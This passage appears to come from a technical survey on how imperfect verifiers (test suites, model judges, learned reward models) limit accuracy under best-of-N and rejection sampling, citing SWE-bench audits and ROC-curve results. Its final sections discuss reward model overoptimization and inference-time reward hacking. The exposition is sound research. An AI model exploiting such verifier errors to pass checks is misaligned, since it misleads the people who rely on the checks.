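The artificial verifiers needed an average of only 1.5 tests per problem to reject three quarters of the wrong programs, while the full suites contain about 40. The researchers could choose those tests well because they already knew which programs were wrong. The first few tests catch the crude failures, and the rest are there to catch programs that are almost right. With N samples, f must be well below 1/N, so sampling 1,000 programs relies heavily on those remaining tests.

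The paper's own method avoids the verifier by training the model on practice problems the model writes itself. It scored best on average at every verifier strength, and raised accuracy by 35 percentage points with no verifier. But it gained almost nothing on the nine problems with solve rates of 10% or less. On those problems, plain sampling did slightly better with the strongest tests, because they could still identify a rare correct program.

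### Tests that are flaky or reject correct programs

The tests discussed so far give consistent results but check too little. Brown and colleagues found two other kinds of problems when they sampled hundreds or thousands of attempts at software tasks.

On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. Some of these tests occasionally failed the benchmark's reference solution. In two cases the code used Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference solutions sort the items and always pass, but some of the model's patches don't sort them and pass only when the items happen to come out in the expected order.

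Repeated sampling makes this worse, since every further attempt is another chance for a wrong patch to pass by luck. If a wrong patch passes one run in 20, f is effectively at least 5% for patches like it. Rerunning the tests on accepted patches is an easy way to reduce this error, and one rerun would lower the 5% to 0.25% if the runs are independent. Rerunning doesn't catch errors on inputs that no test covers. Brown and colleagues got similar results overall after they removed the problems with flaky tests.

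CodeContests has the opposite fault. Of 122 problems that come with Python solutions labelled correct, 35 have tests that reject at least one of those solutions. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. In other cases, the dataset's creators made extra test inputs by altering existing ones, and some of the altered inputs break the problem's rules, for example by including a zero where the description specifies a positive number. To pass such tests, a model has to write a correct program that also matches their quirks, which it can sometimes do by luck if it gets enough tries.

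The software that interprets test results can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues report that the developers of the tool UTBoost repaired the code that interprets SWE-bench's test logs, which changed the verdict for 64 patches on SWE-bench Lite and 79 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Tests that a model writes

Benchmarks come with tests, but a user who asks for a new function usually has none. A model can write the tests too. CodeT, a method from 2022, checks how well sampled programs and model-written tests agree. Later systems such as CodeMonkeys and Agentless similarly use generated tests to choose among candidate patches for real software issues.

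When a model writes both the code and the tests, the tests may share the code's mistakes. If the model misreads the request, it may write a wrong program and a test that expects the wrong behaviour. Stroebl and colleagues left open the effect of model-written tests, but noted that such tests could widen the gap between passing the tests and being correct.

Wu and colleagues describe a study of 449 software issues that measured how often patches that pass generated tests fail the benchmark's hidden tests. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the patches, 229 passed the generated tests, and 50 of those (22%) failed the hidden tests. When GPT-4o wrote them, 176 passed the generated tests, and 58 of those (33%) failed the hidden tests.

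The models then revised their patches after seeing the generated tests' results. Each model had a net gain of 22 accepted patches, but the number of accepted patches that failed the hidden tests rose by 14 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 13 for GPT-4o. Wrong patches therefore made up 27 of the net increase of 44. As discussed in the last section, this kind of feedback could raise f as well as p, and here it added more wrong patches than correct ones to those accepted.

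Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a larger scale in *SWEPatchTest*. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 software issues, about a third of them correct according to the official tests. Twelve coding agents wrote tests for each issue without access to those patches, and the researchers ran every suite on every patch. The first two columns of numbers below are the researchers' averages for four of the agents. The limits come from applying the formula to those averages.

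| Agent writing the tests | Correct patches accepted (t) | Wrong patches not rejected (f, at most) | Limit at p = 0.5 | Limit at p = 0.1 | Limit at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 11% | 81% | 33% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 14% | 83% | 34% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 16% | 79% | 30% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 26% | 75% | 25% | 3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected the most wrong patches but also rejected half of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests accepted three quarters of the correct patches but also accepted more than twice as many wrong ones as GPT-5.6 Sol's did. The ratio t/f is between 3 and 5 for all four agents, so their tests help a good deal when half the candidates are correct but hardly at all when 1% are.

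The averages hide large differences between tasks. On 48% of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected every wrong patch in the collection, and on 29% they accepted every correct one. Only 9.2% of its suites did both and also passed a basic check, which is to fail on the original buggy code and pass on the reference fix. That was the best result of the twelve agents. (The researchers had left out issues where this basic check was easy to satisfy, so the figures describe relatively hard cases.)

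One of GPT-5.6 Sol's test suites produced both errors. The task was to fix Caddy, a web server that failed to start when a setting listed more than one network address. The agent's tests did not check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so they accepted a patch that the official tests reject. They also required an error message when the setting was empty, which the official tests do not, so they rejected a correct patch. The issue mentions neither the order nor the error message, so the agent had to guess what else to check, and the official test writers had chosen differently.

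### How many "solved" issues are really solved

On SWE-bench, the hidden tests come from the code change that fixed the issue in the real project. The developers wrote them to confirm that one fix, not to tell apart hundreds of attempts.

Fixing one issue in Django, a web framework, required changing how it passes a database password to another program. The password has to go through an environment variable, which can only hold text, so the reference fix converts the password to text first. The original test only uses a password that is already text, so 25 patches by coding agents passed the test without converting it.

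In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for cases like this across all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-5 write tests aimed at the code that each fix affects. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and more tests to catch those patches. The original tests had accepted 11,041 patches from the top 30 systems, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had logic errors and 35 were incomplete fixes.

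Other audits of patches that passed have given lower figures, mostly because they looked less hard.

| Audit | Patches that passed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manual review of SWE-agent with GPT-4 | 251 | 12.75% wrong |
| PatchDiff, running all the developers' tests | 877 | 68 fail (7.8%) |
| PatchDiff, comparing behaviour with the reference fix | 877 | 260 differ (30%) |
| UTBoost's added tests | 11,041 | 105 fail (1%) |
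| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 2,184 fail (19.8%) |

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises the manual review, along with several others. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) uses PatchDiff, which generates inputs on which a patch and the reference fix behave differently. A difference is not necessarily an error. The researchers inspected 77 of the patches that differed and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51. If those 77 are typical, about 11% of all passing patches are wrong when every undecided case counts as correct, and about 31% when every one counts as wrong. The SWE-ABS figure falls between the two.

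The SWE-ABS count may include correct patches, because tests written with the reference fix in view can reject patches that differ from it harmlessly. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 issues by hand, found this problem in the new tests for 53 of them, and loosened or removed those tests before arriving at the count of 2,184. If those 53 issues keep their original tests instead, the count falls to 1,683, or 15%. Nobody has checked every rejected patch individually.

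If the strengthened tests are right, they allow a rough estimate of f for a strong agent on real software. The leading system got 37.8% of issues wrong, and the original tests accepted a wrong patch on 16.6% of all issues. That makes f about 44%, higher than the 31% that Iyengar measured for GPT-4o on short functions. At that f, repeated sampling would be limited to about 20% accuracy on an issue that the agent solves in one attempt out of ten.

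This also casts doubt on coverage figures for software tasks. When the benchmark's own tests decide which attempts succeeded, an issue counts as solved even if only a wrong patch passes, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Suppose an agent can never solve an issue, but the tests accept 1% of its wrong patches. After 250 attempts, there is a 92% chance that the issue is counted as solved. Some of the rise from 15.9% to 56% on SWE-bench Lite, described in the first section, could be due to wrong patches that passed, although nobody has measured how much.

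### Correct patches that the benchmark rejects

Overly strict tests, which can reject correct fixes, are also common on the same benchmarks. Aggarwal and Hu (*Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, 2026) had two language models read each issue together with its tests and judge whether a competent developer's correct fix could fail. The two models together flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier human audits had labelled as having overly strict tests, and 4% of those labelled as not having them. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

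In one flagged task, a date picker in Django crashes when someone enters an enormous year. According to the issue, it only needs to stop crashing, but the hidden test requires the software to return exactly the text "0-0-0", which appears nowhere in the issue.

To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the strict requirements, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Loosening tests can also let wrong patches through. When the model had to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. So the 61% probably includes some wrong patches, but many seem to have failed because the tests were too strict.

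OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro reached a similar conclusion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) flawed, and five experienced developers judged 249 (34.1%) flawed. Aggarwal and Hu list overly strict tests among the main causes. OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of the benchmark.

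In a leaderboard score, wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected patches partly cancel out. Stronger tests lowered the scores of the top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified by 14.6 points on average, while accepting the regraded patches would raise such systems' scores by 7 to 12 points. When tests are used to choose which patch to return, the two errors compound. The odds that an accepted patch is right depend on t/f, where t is the share of correct patches that pass and f is the share of incorrect patches that pass. Strict tests lower t and weak tests raise f, so both reduce those odds.

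Some of the remaining disagreements may have no clear resolution. In one study that Wu and colleagues review, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches from older repair systems. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on only 118 of the 189.

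## Scored verifiers and the shape of the ROC curve

A test suite either passes a program or fails it, so for a given generator the tests determine the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f. A reward model or a model judge gives each answer a score, and the user chooses the threshold for accepting an answer. A higher threshold lets through fewer wrong answers but fewer correct ones too. The limit on accuracy under pass/fail checking depends on the ratio t/f, so a user with scores can try to raise the limit by raising the threshold. How well that works depends on which answers get the highest scores.

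Fixed tests accept more of a stronger model's wrong answers, and an adjustable threshold also helps with this problem. Iyengar compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 using 19 reward models on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. For 16 of the reward models, the larger generator's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often than the smaller one's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true for only 9 of the 19, which is about what chance would give.

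### Drawing the curve from ten answers

Suppose a judge scores ten answers to one question. The five correct answers score 0.97, 0.93, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.41, and the five wrong ones score 0.88, 0.62, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.12.

| Lowest accepted score | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | t | f | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 2 | 1 | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| 0.70 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
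| 0.50 | 4 | 3 | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| 0.40 | 5 | 3 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots t on the vertical axis against f on the horizontal axis. When the threshold is above every score, the judge accepts nothing, so the curve starts at the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up one step for each correct answer the judge accepts and right one step for each wrong answer, until it reaches the top right corner.

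The area under the curve is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Here it is 0.80, because the correct answer has the higher score in 20 of the 25 pairs. The slope at a given threshold is how many times more common that score is among correct answers than among wrong ones. *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores* (2026) derives this standard property for continuous and discrete scores.

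With thousands of answers, the steps blend into a smoother line. The curve is concave if it never gets steeper from the bottom left to the top right, which means a higher-scoring answer is at least as likely to be correct as a lower-scoring one.

### From the curve to accuracy

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) proved that, for both rejection sampling and best-of-N, accuracy on a given question depends only on the solve rate p and the verifier's ROC curve. A small reward model and a large judge that reasons at length give the same accuracy if their curves are the same.

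Write T(f) for the true positive rate on the curve at false positive rate f. If rejection sampling continues until an answer passes the threshold, then

accuracy = T(f)p / (T(f)p + f(1 − p))

expected number of draws = 1 / (T(f)p + f(1 − p)).

The accuracy is the precision from the pass/fail case, and it depends on the curve only through the ratio T(f)/f. This ratio is the slope of a straight line from the bottom left corner to the chosen point on the curve. A stricter threshold requires more draws, and it raises accuracy if it makes this line steeper. On a concave curve, the line never gets flatter as the threshold rises. The curve for the ten answers is not concave, and raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 lowers precision from 80% to 67%.

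Best-of-N fails when a wrong candidate has the highest score. Take one candidate, which is wrong with probability 1 − p, and suppose that a fraction f of all wrong answers would score higher than it does. It wins only if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, and each of them does so with probability

ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − T(f)).

For a random wrong answer, f is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging over f and adding up the N candidates gives

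accuracy of best-of-N = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(f)^(N−1) df.

If every correct answer outscores every wrong one, T(f) is always 1 and the formula reduces to coverage. At N = 2, the formula becomes p² + 2p(1 − p)A, where A is the area under the ROC curve. With p = 0.2 and A = 0.80, best-of-two is right about 30% of the time.

### The limit at large N

Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N with ever more samples and rejection sampling with an ever stricter threshold approach the same accuracy,

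T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p),

where T′(0) is the slope of the curve at the bottom left corner. With p = 0.2, a slope of 5 gives a limit of 0.56 and a slope of 20 gives 0.83. A limit of 0.95 would take a slope of 76. If some correct answers outscore every possible wrong answer, the curve starts above zero and the limit is 1.

A pass/fail check is a score with only two values. Its ROC curve starts as a straight line from (0, 0) to (f, t), with slope t/f, so the formula gives the same limit as before. The earlier verifier with t = 1 and f = 0.05, for example, has a slope of 20.

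Only the corner of the ROC curve matters at large N because ψ(f)^(N−1) is close to zero unless nearly all candidates score below the one in question. With 100 samples, the winner usually comes from the top few percent of scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, calculate that at N = 64 the winner is above the 99th percentile about half the time.

Iyengar derived a matching result in terms of precision. If scores fall into bins, best-of-N converges to the precision in the highest bin that any answer reaches. If scores are continuous, it converges to the precision at the top of the range, provided precision approaches a fixed value there. Suppose a judge gives marks out of ten, and 3% of correct answers and 0.3% of wrong ones get a ten. The slope is 10, so with p = 0.2 the limit is 71%, regardless of how well the judge separates correct from wrong answers at lower marks.

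A scored verifier's precision at the top can be higher or lower than a pass/fail judge's. Iyengar tested Weaver, a score that pools many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time with 4 to 64 samples, compared with about 81% for selection by pass/fail judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top-scored answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for selection with a single judge call per answer.

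Judges that score in whole numbers often give several answers the same top score, and best-of-N then picks among them at random. (The formulas still apply if straight lines join the points of the ROC curve.) Finer scores can break these ties. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scores, repeated scoring and splitting the assessment into separate criteria all improve a model verifier, and that better verification improves best-of-N selection on long agent tasks.

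### When more samples lower accuracy

Drawing more samples never lowers accuracy with a pass/fail verifier, though accuracy can level off. With a scored verifier, more samples can lower accuracy, but only if the ROC curve is not concave, which Dorner and colleagues prove for answers that are either right or wrong. An extra sample changes the outcome only when it scores higher than the current best answer, and if the curve is concave, the new answer is at least as likely to be correct as the one it replaces.

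Gui and colleagues prove a more detailed version, using a plot of the chance that an answer is correct against its rank by score. As N grows, best-of-N accuracy can change direction at most as many times as this plot does. Accuracy can decline at large N only if the chance of being correct falls towards the very top of the ranking. A dip lower in the ranking can cause at most a temporary decline, which reverses as N grows.

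This can happen even if wrong answers have lower scores on average. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider a case where the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, best-of-N improves at first and then falls towards zero. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct score at roughly

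N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ_c and μ_w are the mean scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. With standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, N* is about 7 if the means are 1 apart and about 3,000 if they are 2 apart. The formula gives the approximate scale of the turn, not the exact best number of samples.

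Accuracy can also fall at first and then rise as the number of samples N grows. The second sample raises accuracy if the area under the ROC curve is above 0.5 and lowers it if the area is below 0.5. But a judge with an area below 0.5 can still do well at large N if most of the highest-scoring answers are correct.

Gui and colleagues examined real scores for 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, using a public 2024 dataset with 32 answers per prompt. Answers in the top eighth by score were correct less often than the average answer in only six combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks. With one of these reward models, InternLM2-7B, accuracy was 17 points lower at 32 samples than at one. With another, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and fell 6 points by 32. Such declines are a form of what reward-model researchers usually call overoptimization. The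 count of six could miss some cases because 32 answers per prompt give little information about the top 1% of scores.

### Why a few samples do not reveal the limit

Suppose p = 0.2, so that 200 of every 1,000 answers are correct. A judge gives high scores to 20 correct and 8 wrong answers, medium scores to 160 correct and 160 wrong, and low scores to the other 20 correct and 632 wrong. Within the medium and low groups, correct and wrong answers are in random order. The table shows best-of-N accuracy for three possible orders of the 28 high-scoring answers. In the middle case, 12 correct answers are at the top, and the other 8 are mixed at random with the 8 wrong ones.

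| Samples N | Random order | 12 correct answers at the top | 8 wrong answers at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| 10 | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| 100 | 70% | 85% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 100% | 0% |

The area under the ROC curve is 0.85 in all three cases, and a trial with ten samples per question would not be enough to tell them apart. When wrong answers have the highest scores, accuracy peaks at 57% with 28 samples and then falls towards zero as the number of samples grows.

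Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Even after knowing the exact accuracy of rejection sampling at every compute budget up to some maximum, one cannot rule out a limit of 0 or 1, because those accuracies do not depend on how the judge orders the answers above the strictest threshold tried. This order can slightly affect the accuracy of best-of-N even at small N, because best-of-N occasionally draws one of these answers. But for any number of samples, there are judges with limits of 0 and 1 whose best-of-N accuracies up to that number are arbitrarily close to the measured ones.

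If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy can't fall below the level it has already reached. While accuracy is still rising, though, it could level off soon or continue to 100%. The first two columns of the table both come from concave curves, and their limits are 71% and 100%.

Gui and colleagues show that if two judges differ only in how they order the top fraction δ of answers, their best-of-N accuracies differ by at most Nδ. The difference can therefore stay very small and hard to notice until N is around 1/δ, which is about 36 in the example. They advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of samples tested.

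These are worst cases, and forecasts over a short range can work. Iyengar used two to six patches per issue on SWE-bench Verified to predict the accuracy of picking the highest-scoring patch from up to 16. The error averaged 1.6 percentage points with a power-law fit and 3.3 points with Iyengar's own method, which models the scores. That method was also sensitive to assumptions about the highest scores. Replacing the measured upper tail with that of a bell curve changed a 5-point overestimate into a 7-point underestimate.

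Dorner and colleagues also found verifiers that gave similar accuracy with few samples but different accuracy with more. They used Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and verifiers, and asked each verifier to reason about an answer and then score it from 0 to 10. In many of the runs, they averaged five scores per answer. They drew 1,000 responses to each of a few questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On one of these questions, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same for every verifier up to three samples but differed clearly with more samples.

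The predicted accuracies on these questions closely matched the measured ones. But the researchers used the same 1,000 responses to estimate the ROC curve and to simulate the two methods, so the match mostly confirms the formulas. It doesn't show how well a curve from one set of responses predicts results on another. The questions were also atypical, because the researchers had picked ones that Qwen3-1.7B got wrong in an initial run.

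Across the full GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers when little compute was used, but their performance diverged as the number of samples grew. A developer who tested only a few samples per question might conclude that the smaller one was just as good.

### Rejection sampling against best-of-N

Dorner and colleagues prove that, on any concave ROC curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws. Best-of-N always draws N candidates, even if the first has an excellent score. Rejection sampling would stop at that first candidate and can use the saved draws on runs that start badly. With a perfect verifier and a 20% chance that each candidate is correct, rejection sampling needs five draws on average and always ends with a correct answer, while best-of-five finds one only 67% of the time.

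With an imperfect verifier, the advantage of rejection sampling over best-of-N shrinks as the budget grows, because both methods approach the same limit. In the example with the high-scoring answers in random order, rejection sampling reaches 52% at an average of four draws, compared with 44% for best-of-four. At ten draws the figures are 56% and 55%, and at 100 they are 71% and 70%.

Dorner and colleagues saw the same pattern on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator. Rejection sampling did better at low compute, and best-of-N caught up as compute increased. They capped rejection sampling at 25 draws and counted a question as wrong if no answer passed. Rejection sampling also did better on a single question where the verifier's curve was not fully concave, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on full concavity.

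Despite this advantage, rejection sampling has two practical drawbacks. The user controls how much compute it uses only indirectly, by choosing a threshold, and the number of draws varies from run to run. It is also hard to run in parallel, because each draw is made only if the last one failed, while best-of-N can generate all its candidates at once.

A threshold can also be a poor choice if the system has to draw all N candidates anyway. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar compared picking the highest-scoring patch with picking at random among the patches above a threshold. With two or more patches per issue, picking the highest-scoring patch did better than every threshold tested. This result is compatible with the theorem because the benefit of rejection sampling comes from stopping early.

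### Limits on how far selection may move from the generator

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, add a constraint on how far selection may shift answers away from the generator's usual output. They call this constraint coverage, but it is unrelated to coverage in the sense of pass@N. It caps the average factor by which selection raises the probability of the answers it returns. If p = 0.2, a system that returns only correct answers makes each of them five times as likely as before, so a cap below five rules out such a system.

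The gap between an imperfect pass/fail verifier's result and the best result the limit allows depends on how tight the limit is. When the limit is tight, loosening it widens the gap, because a perfect verifier could gain more from the change. In an intermediate range, loosening the limit can shrink the gap if the verifier is accurate enough. Once the limit is loose, loosening it further doesn't change the gap.

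Mukherjee and colleagues describe this final gap as governed by Youden's index, which is t − f. Their formula for it is

(1 − p)(1 − p(t − f)/s),

where s is the share of all candidates that the verifier accepts. This simplifies to f(1 − p)/s, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so it is the same precision limit as before. Youden's index alone doesn't determine it. A verifier with t = 1 and f = 0.05 has an index of 0.95, and so does one with t = 0.95 and f = 0. At p = 0.2, the final gap is 17 percentage points for the verifier that accepts some wrong answers and zero for the one that accepts none.

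The constraint also affects the choice of method. Ordinary rejection sampling breaks a tight limit because it throws away every answer that the verifier rejects, and best-of-N breaks it once N is too large. Mukherjee and colleagues propose versions of rejection sampling that sometimes keep a rejected answer and so stay within the limit. They recommend methods of this type when the limit is tight and best-of-N when it is loose. (Reinforcement learning often penalises a similar kind of departure, and Dorner and colleagues prove that training on a pass/fail verdict converges to rejection sampling as the penalty goes to zero.)

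## Learned reward models: accuracy that rises and then falls

A reward model learns from examples, such as pairs of answers that people have compared or solutions marked right or wrong. Its scores are estimates, and some are too high. Because best-of-N selects by score, it tends to pick answers that the reward model overrates. This makes accuracy fall as N grows only if the highest-scoring answers are right less often than those just below them, which is the failure of concavity described in the last section.

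### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a reward model scores six answers, and each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. The errors average zero.

| Answer | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| B | 6 | +3 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 4 | +1 | 5 |
| E | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| F | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Best-of-six returns B, whose score is 3 points too high, and passes over E, which is better. Selection still helps a little, because B's quality is 6 and the average is 5.5. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this selection error to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated what the item is worth.

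The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case where quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves. Measured from the averages, the share of a score that reflects true quality is then

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, half of any high score is error, on average. The next table gives the expected results when both quantities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

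| Samples N | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Best true quality among the N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The scores exaggerate the improvement by a factor of two, but true quality keeps rising. Errors of this kind never make more samples harmful.

### Light and heavy tails

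Extreme values are very rare in a bell curve. Other distributions produce them more often, which changes the results of selection. An error X is heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. This means that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Otherwise, the error is light-tailed.

Suppose true quality still follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1. One answer in 100 has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. A true quality above 5 occurs less than once in three million answers, so nearly every answer that scores above 10 does so because of a large error. Answers scoring above 10 have an average true quality of about 0.2, and those scoring above 100 average about 0.02. A user who draws 10,000 answers and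 picks the one with the highest score gets an answer about as good as a single random draw.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove both halves of this contrast in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Their paper is mostly about reinforcement learning, but two of its theorems cover a simpler method that keeps every answer scoring above a rising threshold, which is close to best-of-N with ever more samples. Suppose the error is independent of quality. If the error's tail is heavy, and much heavier than that of quality, the average quality of the selected answers falls back to the average for unselected answers as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough, average quality rises without limit, provided quality has no upper limit.

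For answers that are either right or wrong, the same contrast appears in the slope of the ROC curve at its bottom left corner. This slope sets the limit of best-of-N. If a wrong answer scores X and a correct one scores 1 + X, where X is the scoring error and has the same distribution for both, the slope is the factor by which errors far out in the tail get rarer with each extra point.

| Tail of the error | Slope at the corner | Limit on accuracy at p = 0.2 |
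|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Unlimited | 100% |
| Exponential, ten times rarer per point | 10 | 71% |
| Power law, such as 1/x² | 1 | 20% |

Accuracy levels off at 71% in the exponential case, even though that case counts as light-tailed. So "light enough" in the second theorem is a stricter condition than light-tailed. It requires each extra point of error to make an error rarer by a factor that grows without limit.

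To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for token strings with extremely high scores found none. The researchers conclude that the errors are probably light-tailed, although they could measure only the scores, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

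### Errors that depend on quality

Other researchers had already measured a fall in quality that light-tailed, independent errors can't explain. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors are not independent of quality.

They give an example in which the reward model is unbiased at every level of quality. True quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but when quality is between −1 and 1 it adds an error with standard deviation 2. Working this through, answers with a score of 2 have an average quality of about 0.9, because many of them really are that good. Answers with a score of 4 average only about 0.3, since an answer of middling quality with a lucky error is far more common than one whose quality is truly 4. (At still higher scores the average slowly climbs again towards 1. The paper gives the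 limit as 0, but within the noisy group the better answers increasingly dominate.)

Gao and colleagues suggest a more concrete way for error and quality to become linked. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. This works when choosing among a few samples, but the highest-scoring answer among thousands may be longer than anything in the training data, and the extra length then adds no quality.

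Comparing best-of-N with a single random sample can show whether a reward model's errors are linked to answer quality. If the errors are independent of quality, best-of-N can't do worse on average than one random sample, because for any given error a better answer gets a higher score and so is more likely to be chosen. When best-of-N accuracy drops below that of a single sample, the reward model must be overrating bad answers in particular.

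As N grows, true quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. No other pattern is possible if quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. Khalaf and colleagues, who describe these four patterns, present a theorem that rules out any others for every bounded measure of true quality. That claim is too broad, because it leaves out the temporary declines that Gui and colleagues allow for.

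### Early measurements

In the 2021 paper *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, OpenAI researchers drew 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a 6-billion-parameter verifier on the labels. A solution that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning therefore counted as correct. On test problems, accuracy improved up to about 400 candidate solutions per problem and then started to fall. The researchers attributed the fall to wider searches eventually finding solutions that the verifier wrongly scores highly. They used 100 candidates for most experiments, which captured most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation.

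They also found that a small verifier selecting among a large generator's solutions worked much better than a large verifier selecting among a small generator's. This suggested to them that the verifier relied on fairly coarse signs of correctness. Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer helped, and the best number of voters was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200.

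Gao and colleagues set out to measure the whole curve. Using human judges would have required a huge number of comparisons, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the ground truth. A language model wrote pairs of responses to everyday instructions, and the gold model labelled the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. They then ran best-of-n with each small model and used the gold model to score the response it selected.

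They plotted the gold score against how far selection had moved the responses from the original model. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 1.4 for 10 samples, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the formula that fitted the average gold score was

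R = d(α − βd),

where R is the improvement over a single sample, and α and β are constants for each reward model. The score first rises with d, peaks at d = α/(2β), and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Because d grows slowly with n, the gain declines gradually. If it peaks at 100 samples, the formula predicts that it falls to 92% of its peak value at 1,000 samples, 74% at 10,000, and zero at about five million.

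Gold scores peaked higher with larger reward models, and both constants changed smoothly with reward model size. More training data also raised gold scores and reduced the decline, but reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

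Using a gold model in place of human raters made the experiment affordable, but it leaves out some sources of error. The gold model only approximates human judgement, so a response could raise the gold score without being better for a person. All the reward models also had the same GPT-3 architecture as the gold model, and if they share its errors, the measured decline would be too small. The gold labels were perfectly consistent, unlike those of human raters. Gao and colleagues add that their generators were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn against extrapolating the curves to systems that could.

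### A bound with a falling term and a rising term

Gao and colleagues fitted their curve to one family of models. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound that applies to any generator and reward model and depends on two quantities.

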